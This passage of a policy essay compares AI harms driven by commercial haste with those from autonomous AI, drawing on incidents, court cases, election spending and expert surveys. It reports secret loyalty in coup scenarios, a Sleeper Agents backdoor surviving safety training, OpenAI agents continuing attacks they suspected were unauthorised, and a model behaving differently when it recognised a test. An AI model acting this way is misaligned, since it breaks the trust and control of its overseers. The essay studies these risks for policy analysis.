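None of these harms is close to a catastrophe today, if a catastrophe means very many deaths or lasting damage to a society. Carvalho explores how lost income could lead to one, and calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome. For this to happen, AI and robots would have to do nearly all valuable work, leaving most people unable to earn a living. Those people would also have to lose the political power to claim a share of what the machines produce.

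Carvalho thinks the economic change could cause the political one. Elites have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to accept public education and welfare. If machines replaced all three, that reason would disappear. People might also stop learning difficult skills once AI did everything better, which would make them even easier to replace. Carvalho considers what colonialism did to indigenous societies the closest precedent.

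The weakest step in the scenario is the public's loss of political power. Voters would still outnumber owners and would have years of falling incomes in which to react. A small group would have to gain control of elections, courts or armed force before the public used them to demand a share of the wealth, and a record low labour share is not evidence that this is happening.

A crash would have to cause much more than a recession to do lasting damage, since economies usually recover from recessions. It might do so if banks failed, governments couldn't afford to rescue them, and years of unemployment brought down a political system. Governments have less room to borrow than they once had, but they could still respond. The BIS calculates that underlying budget deficits in advanced economies, before interest payments, have averaged 1.9% of GDP since 2022, compared with 1.1% over the previous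 two decades.

Dependence on one supplier could become catastrophic if a country couldn't run its hospitals, payments or power grid without that supplier's AI. Carvalho warns that AI companies could then cut off a whole country, and that the effect would resemble a national strike. Today most essential services could return to older software and human staff, at some cost. They would have no fallback if they dismissed the staff, discarded the old systems and had no other model ready to take over.

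## Tracing the harm to security

Harms to prosperity mostly develop over months or years, but harm to security can happen very quickly. On October 29, 2026, thieves began emptying the accounts of Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and drained the first five within four minutes. They took about $6.3 billion in all.

Commerce could contribute to this harm in several ways. A company in a hurry can deploy AI carelessly, or leave a weakness in software that millions of others rely on. AI companies can gain influence over governments. In the most extreme case, whoever controls the best AI could take power with very few helpers.

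### The theft from Binance

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the exchange's own findings. The intrusion began in June, when an engineer downloaded a tampered software tool. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September they tricked one of those colleagues with a fake job interview. On October 20 they used that person's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to reach two more developers' systems. The theft followed nine days later.

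American investigators blame a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor for the Binance theft, according to *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). North Korea denies it.

The AI tool seems to have worked for the wrong person, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it had aims of its own. Better alignment would therefore have helped only if the tool could have recognised an impostor. The remaining question is whether commercial pressure made the tool easier to misuse.

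The best evidence that haste played a part comes from Yi He, Binance's co-chief executive. Three weeks before the theft, Yi He described the company as "All in AI" and hoped to make financial products as easy to use as short videos (吴说区块链's *何一：币安 All in AI，希望金融产品像刷短视频一样简单*, 2026). In late November, Yi He said that Binance had loosened some staff permissions during the year's AI push (EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push*). InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reports a further statement that this broad access may be linked to the theft, although nobody has established the final technical cause.

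Others put less weight on AI. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only the tool was new and the other steps were classic. "None of it required a model," Segal said. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blames "vibe coding", or writing software by telling an AI what one wants. This refers to the first engineer, who was looking for an AI coding tool when the tampered download appeared, but a fake version of any popular program could have worked too.

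Exchanges also had older weaknesses. Jonathan Alexander, the technology chief of the security firm OpenZeppelin, asks in 凤凰网's *黑客盗走63亿美元，币安暴露的漏洞远不止一台电脑* (2026) why some exchanges still lack strict internal barriers and automatic stops on unusual transfers. One reason is that some supporters of cryptocurrency think such limits conflict with its principles. Another is that the United States has no single federal set of cybersecurity rules for exchanges, and the rules vary by state.

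The rush to adopt AI probably made one step of the theft easier, but the theft had several other causes. Whether the rush was for profit is less clear. Binance wanted more customers, which is a commercial motive, but no published evidence shows that a rival or an investor determined the speed of adoption. To settle this, an outsider would need to know who asked for the wider permissions and whether anyone objected.

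Binance has promised to cover all customer losses, and by November 3 token issuers and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. The company may therefore end up paying for much of the financial harm from its own mistake. Yonhap's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026) reports the US State Department's concern that North Korea uses cybercrime to finance its weapons programmes. If the FBI is right about the thieves, people who have never owned cryptocurrency bear part of the security risk.

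Laundering the money is a clearer case of profit at others' expense, and it hardly needed AI. More than $600 million passed through THORChain, a service that doesn't require users to identify themselves. InternetUA reports that THORChain kept processing such transfers after the FBI asked operators to block them. It also reports that the analysis firm TRM Labs thinks THORChain may have earned up to $1 million in fees.

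### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the evidence and called off the operation. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

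Schuler (2026) explains in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* how the error spread. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into an intelligence report that looked like any other.

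Before that second use of AI, writing a formal report took enough work that the format was some evidence that someone had checked the claim. Now that software can produce the format in seconds, a polished report no longer gives readers that evidence.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the episode "almost started a war". That is one person's judgment. A boarding might not have led to fighting, but it would still have been dangerous for armed Americans to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was actually carrying.

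Commerce played at most an indirect part in this. The analyst wasn't working for profit, and the accounts don't name the company that supplied the chatbot. The haste came from the government. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force, although its organisations still had no single standard for verifying AI output. The vendor would share the blame if it had oversold the chatbot's accuracy, but there is no evidence so far that it did.

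The case is also a poor example of AI acting on its own. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, but a wrong answer doesn't show that it had a different aim from the analyst's. The error was an ordinary malfunction that people failed to catch, and it doesn't support either side of the argument about AI risk.

### The PHP flaws, and who pays for repairs

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On October 21, 2026, PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*, the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK reported on October 26 that attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately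 left vulnerable, but that nobody had reported mass exploitation.

A model that can find a flaw for a defender can also find it for an attacker. Defenders have one lasting advantage because they can search their own code before releasing it, and a flaw they fix is gone for everyone who installs the fix. But attackers need only one flaw and don't have to wait for anyone's approval.

Speed matters most in the days after a fix appears, because attackers can use the fix to locate the flaw. Suppose a million websites have a flaw, and half of those still exposed install the fix each week. If attackers need two weeks to work out how to use the flaw, 250,000 sites will still be exposed. If AI cuts that to two days, about 820,000 will still be exposed, even though the fix is just as good and the people who wrote it are just as skilled.

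AI also helps with repairs and detection, so its net effect on security could be good or bad. The Block's *Binance says AI security systems prevented $10.5 billion in user losses* (2026) reports a claim by Binance, a large defender, that its AI tools had protected customers from scams. The total includes $1.98 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone, or about $86 for each of the 22.9 million attempts it says it stopped. The figures are Binance's own, and it has an incentive to count generously. However, its research arm had estimated that AI was twice as good at exploiting weaknesses as at detecting them.

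The commercial problem is mostly about who pays. Suppose a thorough audit of a piece of shared software costs $100,000 and would save each of a million website owners an average of $1. The audit is worth ten times its cost, but no single owner would pay for it, and everyone hopes that somebody else will. Much of the software that businesses share is free, and its maintainers are often volunteers or depend on donations. A company that sells a better flaw-finding model collects the revenue, while the maintainers have to handle the extra reports and the website owners have to install the fixes.

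The AI companies did not put these flaws into PHP and, as far as anyone knows, their models helped to find them before criminals did. Commerce is to blame only for giving the people who maintain shared software less time to prepare than they would have in a slower industry. Every few months, companies release models that are better at hacking, partly because their rivals do. Most of this complaint would disappear if the companies paid for audits in proportion to the abilities they sell.

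### Money in elections

Companies that can't be made to pay for the harm they cause have an interest in keeping it that way. Their main means of protecting that interest in the 2026 American elections was the super PAC, a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its largest donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million, mostly on state races. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports regulation. The groups that wanted lighter rules then had more than nine times as much money as Anthropic had given to the other side.

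These sums, though enormous for politics, are tiny for the industry. $125 million is a hundredth of 1% of OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation. Suppose a proposed law would lower the value of a company that size by 1%, or $12.5 billion. Spending $125 million to stop the law would break even if it reduced the chance of the law passing by one percentage point. This is the simplest way concentrated wealth can turn into influence, and it doesn't require anyone to break a rule.

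The election results show that influence has limits. In a North Carolina primary in March 2026, a group with money from Public First supported Representative Valerie Foushee, who won narrowly. In two Illinois primaries that month, Leading the Future's Democratic arm backed Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. Other interests spent heavily on some of the same candidates, so nobody can say how many votes the AI money changed. In November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and Political Wire reported that they sided against the industry in nearly all of them.

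But election results may understate the money's influence. Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that its first target would be Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. An announcement like that can make other legislators cautious, whoever wins the race. Measuring this effect would require evidence about bills that sponsors weakened or that nobody introduced, which is hard to get.

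### A company that refused its government

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons is the best-known case of a company limiting what a government can do. The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. A court in California found the first designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, while an appeals court upheld the second by two votes to one. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

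The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That worry is reasonable, whatever one thinks of the designation. If an army relies on a model, the unelected company that trains it can affect what the army is able to do.

The counterargument is that legislators wrote much of the law when mass surveillance cost too much to be practical, so "every lawful purpose" may now include things that no legislature considered. A supplier's refusal might be the only limit left until legislators update the law. That protection is useful but fragile, because it depends on who runs the company and whether its rivals also refuse. Hours after the government acted against Anthropic in February, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

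The refusal lost Anthropic business, so profit doesn't explain it. But the case shows that a private company can have near-veto power over a public decision, and a less scrupulous company could use that power to demand money or favours.

### Seizing power with fewer helpers

On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Legislators got in anyway and voted the decree down within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it gave some of the credit to citizens who resisted and soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

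The episode shows the limit that AI might remove, though AI played no part in it. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, explains how in its profile of extreme power concentration. Anyone who wants to rule has always needed officials, engineers and soldiers, all of whom can refuse. If AI systems can do that work, the people who control the systems need fewer helpers, and those they replace lose their bargaining power. A small group could then take over by force, or gradually and by mostly legal means.

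Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, identify three things that would make this easier:

- *Loyalty to one leader.* A head of state or chief executive replaces staff with AI that obeys that person alone, even when the orders are illegal.
- *Secret loyalty.* Someone trains a model to serve them while it appears to serve everybody, and the model passes this on when it helps to build its successors.
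- *Exclusive access.* A few people can use AI that is much better at planning, persuasion or hacking than anything their opponents have.

The more helpers a plot needs, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse. If a plot needs 500 officers and each has a 99% chance of going along, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If it needs only 20, the chance is 82%. Real officers don't decide independently, though. The political scientist Naunihal Singh has argued that soldiers in a coup mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win, so a plot can succeed even though many of them dislike it.

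Five hundred copies of one AI model, given the same order, will probably all comply or all refuse. A model that reliably refused to help with a coup would therefore be a stronger barrier than any officer corps, but one with a secret loyalty to the plotters would be no barrier. Some evidence suggests that such a loyalty could survive ordinary safety training. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) gave models a hidden harmful behaviour that appeared only after a trigger, and standard training methods failed to remove it. The triggers were simple, however, and the behaviour was far less complex than plotting on somebody's behalf for years.

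One objection to the scenario is that AI can't yet replace an army. Somebody has to hold the buildings, and robots that could do so in large numbers don't exist. This is mostly consistent with the scenario, which concerns later systems, but it means there should be visible warning signs, such as armed forces buying autonomous weapons in bulk.

Competition is another obstacle to a takeover, because exclusive access requires a large lead and several companies now have models of similar ability. Competition also makes companies careless, but merging them into one project to address that would remove this obstacle.

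I find a third objection the most relevant to the commercial argument, as it concerns who the plotters would be.

Governments have the soldiers, the police and the courts, and the Pentagon dispute suggests that a government can hurt an AI company far more easily than a company can hurt a government. A president or a general is therefore a more likely plotter than a chief executive. Such a plotter would have a political motive and would use AI supplied by companies. Commercial pressure would still matter if it led companies to sell AI that obeys one official without question, or to skip the checks that would reveal a secret loyalty.

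No AI-enabled coup has happened, so any estimate of the likelihood is guesswork. The risk deserves attention mainly because a coup would be so hard to reverse.

### Rivalry with China

Whenever someone proposes to slow AI down, companies and officials reply that China would not. Critics suspect that the companies encourage this rivalry because it pays. There is some support for that suspicion in what different companies have asked for:

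| Company | What it has said the rivalry calls for | How that would help the company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Relief from state AI laws, and freedom to train on copyrighted material | Lower costs and fewer rules |
| Nvidia | Permission to sell more chips to China, so that Chinese buyers don't turn to Huawei | More sales |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports to China | Weaker Chinese competitors |

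Nvidia and Anthropic draw opposite conclusions from the same rivalry with China, and each conclusion suits the company that drew it. An official who hears a company cite this rivalry should therefore ask what the company would have wanted if China had no AI industry. OpenAI, for example, would presumably still have wanted fewer state laws.

None of this makes the argument false or insincere. In September 2025 Anthropic gave up revenue by ending sales to majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they were based. People can also sincerely believe something that benefits them.

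The reply is that a careful country or company that slows down alone gives the advantage to a less careful rival. This is a serious argument, but it depends on several assumptions. The rival must keep going at full speed, and it must be less careful. Moonshot removed hacking material from its training data, which suggests that Chinese companies aren't always less careful. Being first must also bring a lasting advantage, and the rival's lead must be more dangerous than the accidents that hurrying would cause at home.

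Even if all of that is true, the argument justifies less than the people who use it tend to claim. A leader that is six months ahead can spend three of those months on testing and still be first. It also loses almost no time by running safeguards it already has, such as the monitoring software that OpenAI left off before the Hugging Face breach. And if haste leaves a company's models easy to steal, the company loses its lead to the rival anyway.

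The argument is strongest when the lead is very small and the precaution takes a long time. A company two months ahead would fall behind if it paused for a year, and if it believes its rival is reckless, it has a reason not to pause. Chinese open models trail the best American ones by only months, so this situation is plausible. That is a good reason to seek limits that bind both countries and let each check on the other, but not to oppose a domestic rule that would delay companies by a few weeks.

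## Weighing this danger against that of autonomous AI

The public dispute over which danger is greater began on September 8, 2026, when a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

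### The case for fearing the systems

Coxon worries less about what today's models can do than about AI making itself more intelligent. He expects systems that can hack anything and acquire real power and resources. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon didn't accuse either company of faking its safety work. Coxon thinks the work is inadequate for the pressure the companies are under. He says researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thinks private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build such systems.

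More senior people agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who wrote *What failure looks like*, as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

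*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil, another AI researcher. Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil thinks the chance is about 20%. They agree that even a chance of about 20% calls for a serious plan. They disagree about how well such systems would treat people, and about how much it matters that current models mostly seem nice.

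The argument for worrying about autonomous AI holds even if the danger is uncertain and the machine isn't malicious. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that companies will build something better than any expert within about two years. If the people responsible for controlling it don't know how, and competition discourages each company from stopping, then waiting for proof is a large gamble.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from losing control of AI to everyone dying. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) argues that even a hostile superintelligence would need some way to kill every last person, and that nobody has convincingly explained how it would. But a disaster could be terrible without killing everyone, so this objection applies much more to extinction than to loss of control.

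### The case for fearing the companies

In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate. He says its leaders present themselves as geniuses whose work outsiders can't understand, and present technical progress as a law of nature, and that journalists then assume the people who build AI must know best how dangerous it is. For Ball, the real counterargument is about this framing rather than the probabilities.

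He is right that someone can be an expert at training models without knowing much about how civilisations fall, and that is a good reason to treat Hubinger's 10% as a personal estimate. But it doesn't show that the true figure is lower, and an official deciding how much to spend on the problem still needs an estimate.

In *The media has the AI threat all wrong*, the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx (2026) argues that generative AI is harming people today and that science-fiction scenarios waste time. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026), written for one side of a paired debate, describes the greater threat as environmental and blames the AI companies. The strength of this position is that it concerns harm people can already measure.

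SE Gyges argues more directly against the fear of autonomous AI. AI depends on people around the clock for electricity, hardware and maintenance, so people can unplug it. The models behind the recent break-ins had been told to hack, and only hacked the wrong targets. Companies now watch their models more closely, and SE Gyges sees no big incident since July. Meanwhile, the companies have become a "trillion-dollar-plus blob of power", and they encourage talk of an arms race with China, which could bring them defence contracts.

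Current AI systems can be unplugged, but somebody has to notice the problem and be willing to act. OpenAI took about a week to learn of its part in the attack on Hugging Face. A company may also hesitate to switch off a system that earns it billions, so commercial pressure can weaken the safeguard that SE Gyges relies on.

The description of the break-ins fits Anthropic's models better than OpenAI's agents. Anthropic blamed its three cases on a mistake that gave the models internet access, whereas some of OpenAI's agents suspected that their attack was unauthorised but carried on.

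Both sides accuse frontier companies of recklessness, so they agree more than their headlines suggest. By the sorting test, the disaster Coxon fears belongs to both channels, because it requires a misaligned system and a company rushing too much to fix it. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a very capable system could turn against everyone, including its owner.

### Is talk of extinction a sales pitch?

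Several critics think warnings of extinction are good for business. According to Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), a technology powerful enough to destroy everyone also sounds worth a huge investment. Serazio (2026) likewise says in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the warnings advertise AI's extraordinary power. In *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, Ahmed (2026) suggests a political motive, arguing that the warnings help large AI companies justify restrictions on smaller rivals and gain influence over regulation.

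Warnings about autonomous AI can make money for AI companies whether or not the speakers intend them to, and whether or not the warnings are true. Marcus accepts that the insiders are sincere, but argues that a decade of these warnings has made frontier companies richer and more powerful. He writes that venture capitalists invest billions more every time people warn that AI will kill everyone.

But investors have other reasons to put money into AI, such as businesses' fast-growing spending on it. In the autumn of 2026, investor demand was weaker than expected for OpenAI but strong for Anthropic, and neither result shows how the warnings affected investors.

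The September warnings would have been rather strange advertising. Coxon left the industry. About two months before Anthropic sold shares, Hubinger told the public that the company had no plan for its hardest problem. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, which would wreck the companies' business plans.

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects posts from nine insiders. One of them, Anthropic's Drake Thomas, wrote that he would burn his "equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asks whether he and his colleagues would do so once the company went public. The question is fair, since he could write this without giving up any equity.

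Ahmed's charge is harder to dismiss because it concerns companies, not individual researchers. For example, a shared limit on the speed of AI development would tend to keep the leading companies ahead, and strict rules are easier for a rich company to follow. A company can also support the same policy out of both sincere fear and commercial interest.

A motive to exaggerate does not show that a claim is false. Suppose an analyst starts with a 5% estimate that the danger is real, and thinks companies would issue warnings 80% of the time if it were real and 40% of the time if it weren't. After hearing a warning, the analyst should raise the estimate to

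(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.40) ≈ 9.5%

If companies would issue warnings 80% of the time whether or not the danger is real, a warning should leave an analyst's 5% estimate of the danger's probability unchanged. A sales motive can make a warning worthless as evidence, and the analyst should then set it aside and look at other evidence, such as tests and incidents. A warning should lower the estimate only if companies are more likely to warn when the danger is not real.

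Critics also say warnings about autonomous AI distract people from present harms. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) cites a September poll of about 2,300 respondents by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic-aligned firm. 64% thought advanced AI was likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually, and 80% expected extensive job losses within five to ten years. People seem able to worry about both, although the poll can't show what they would have thought without the warnings. A technology policy group has accused the firm of asking leading questions about AI.

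### What 272 experts thought

Expert surveys depend less on what a few insiders choose to say in public. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own.

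The study covered 24 risks, and experts judged the severity of only those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, based on how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy.

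They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Average severity, business as usual (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
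| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the three means little. The categories don't match the two channels either. "Dangerous capabilities" includes harm by malicious people as well as by misaligned systems, and "competitive dynamics" includes races between states. The study's separate category for misalignment is closer to the autonomous channel. Experts gave it a 9% chance of catastrophe with mitigations, eight points lower than under business as usual, which implies about 17% without mitigations. The 17% is almost the same as the business-as-usual figure for power centralisation, the category closest to the first link of the commercial argument.

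Experts estimated that pragmatic mitigations would cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half and the chance from power centralisation by about two-fifths. They may think races are easier to fix than concentrated power. But the study deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so the experts may have had different policies in mind.

The definition of catastrophe is also so broad that two experts who both answered "20%" could have been imagining very different events. Nvidia's one-day loss after DeepSeek's release was more than five times the financial threshold, so an expert who counted a fall in share prices as a financial loss could have called it a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

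### What forecasters thought

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 with a much stricter definition of catastrophe. It asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions, about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the median expert's answers:

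| Progress in AI by 2030 | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI can match or surpass the best people | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The figures for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high with rapid progress. The two scenarios also differ in how capable AI becomes, so the increase can't be attributed to speed alone. The forecasters said that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but the figures don't separate this effect from the danger of the systems themselves.

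The survey also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts thought that such an event, if it happens, is equally likely to come before or after 2035, which implies a roughly 31% chance by 2035. They most often expected it to result from errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks.

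The Delphi panel seems to have been more pessimistic. It gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone, even though its definition of catastrophe set the same financial threshold and a far higher threshold for deaths. The Delphi study also counted damage to democracy or privacy, which may explain part of the difference. The choice of participants may explain another part, since Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves, and such people may worry more than others.

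Surveys like these can show what informed people believe, how much they disagree and which risks they think governments can reduce. They can't measure how often AI catastrophes happen, because none has happened yet. They also can't establish which danger is greater, because neither survey included questions about whether the harm would still occur if AI obeyed perfectly or if companies had no reason to hurry. A survey that included both questions for each disaster would be much more useful for settling the dispute.

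### Comparing the channels

| | Commercial channel | Autonomous channel |
|---|---|---|
| *Likelihood* | Smaller harms need no further progress in AI | Serious harm probably needs more capable systems |
| *Worst case* | A few people rule permanently | Everyone dies |
| *Reversibility* | Good while the public keeps its political power | Good while people can switch systems off |
| *Warning signs* | Mostly slow and public | Possibly brief or hidden |
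| *Quality of evidence* | Long experience of smaller harms | Laboratory tests and a few recent incidents |

Over the next few years, commercial pressure seems more likely than autonomous AI to cause harm short of a catastrophe, because a company can already use an obedient model to mislead customers. The comparison is much harder for catastrophes. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives about a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. That is five times the chance given for AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050. But commercial pressure might have little to do with such a change, since politicians can end democracy for their own reasons.

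The worst outcomes of the two dangers are closer in severity than they first appear. Extinction is worse than a permanent dictatorship because it leaves nobody to recover, but philosophers who study existential catastrophe often count both, since either could destroy humanity's long-term potential. Commercial pressure could also lead to extinction if it makes a company rush to release a system that kills everyone.

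Harm from concentrated wealth and harm from autonomous AI both become hard to reverse once people lose the means to correct them. A government can tax a fortune or break up a company as long as voters control the government. Engineers can stop a misaligned system as long as it can't copy itself beyond their reach or persuade someone to protect it. Engineers could lose control within days if AI improved suddenly, whereas voters would more often lose it over years, except in a coup.

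Warning signs of commercial harm are easier to track than those of autonomous AI, because public companies publish accounts and governments publish wage statistics. Incidents give some warning of the danger from autonomous AI. PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had found six more instances of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models. But good test results are less reassuring than they look, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, as Claude Fable 5.2 did with its vending machine.

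There is good evidence that both dangers cause small harms, but poor evidence that either would cause catastrophic ones. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts think the incidents on record call for tighter oversight, not panic. That is reasonable advice for systems like today's. Anyone who expects AI to surpass every human expert by 2029 has to rely much more on theory, because those incidents involved weaker systems.

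### Counting the same danger twice

Adding the risk from commercial haste to the risk from autonomous AI can count the same danger twice. Suppose autonomous AI carries a 5% chance of disaster, and three of those percentage points exist only because of companies' haste. Ending the haste would lower the risk to 2%. A risk register that listed "autonomous AI, 5%" and "commercial haste, 3%" separately would add up to 8%, although the total risk is 5%.

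Coxon could cite those three points as a reason to fear AI, and Marx could cite them as a reason to fear companies. Both would be right, but adding their figures together would count those points twice.

The official can avoid the mistake by dividing the risk according to what would remove it. The table adds 1% for disasters in which an obedient system does harm because of commercial pressure, and treats the three kinds of disaster as mutually exclusive.

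| Part of the risk | Chance | Would ending haste and other commercial pressure remove it? | Would perfect alignment remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned system causes a disaster because of haste | 3% | Yes | Yes |
| A misaligned system causes a disaster even without haste | 2% | No | Yes |
| An obedient system causes a disaster because of commercial pressure | 1% | Yes | No |
| Total | 6% | 2% would remain | 1% would remain |

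Nobody knows the real figures. The three-fifths is the hardest to estimate because it depends on what companies would do without competition, which the race models can only calculate from assumptions. An honest register might therefore give a range for each line.

MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' warning not to combine the Delphi figures into a single figure, because the categories overlap. The figures for dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and power centralisation add up to 56.1%, but if the three kinds of catastrophe overlapped as much as possible, the chance of at least one would be only 21.5%. The study doesn't show where the chance lies between those two numbers.

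### Losing control without a rebellion

Some accounts don't treat the channels as separate dangers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose control of its own future even if no AI tried to seize power. It gives two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative.

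AI could weaken people's role in both making decisions and doing work. A company that insists on human decisions may lose to one that lets AI make them faster. AI workers also cost little to copy, don't need rest and face fewer regulations than human workers. Once people expect a job to disappear, they have less reason to train for it, which makes it even easier for employers to automate the job.

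The effects then spread from one system to another. Companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence politics and culture, and the resulting policies make them richer. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. At first, people might be better off while losing influence. Later, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, so that many people couldn't meet their basic needs even in a booming economy. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could be permanent and plausibly lead to human extinction.

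The process starts as a commercial danger, because competition drives it and it can happen even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks. The result is much the same as with autonomous AI, in that people can't control what AI does. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

One objection is that people would notice the process and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the institutions people would use to resist would be weakening at the same time. That would make resistance difficult, but it would not necessarily fail. American voters, for example, turned against data centres long before AI had replaced most workers.

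A more serious objection is that owners could order AI systems to stop if the systems still obeyed them. Humanity would then still have control, though most people might have lost it to a small group. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI's work to become too fast and complex for anyone to oversee, and expect owners who insist on oversight to lose to those who don't. They may be right while competition is fierce, but a monopoly or a strong government could keep people in charge without losing to competitors. Their account is therefore most convincing for a world of many competing companies and weak governments. If there are only a few powerful owners, rule by those owners seems the greater danger.

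### Harms that make each other worse

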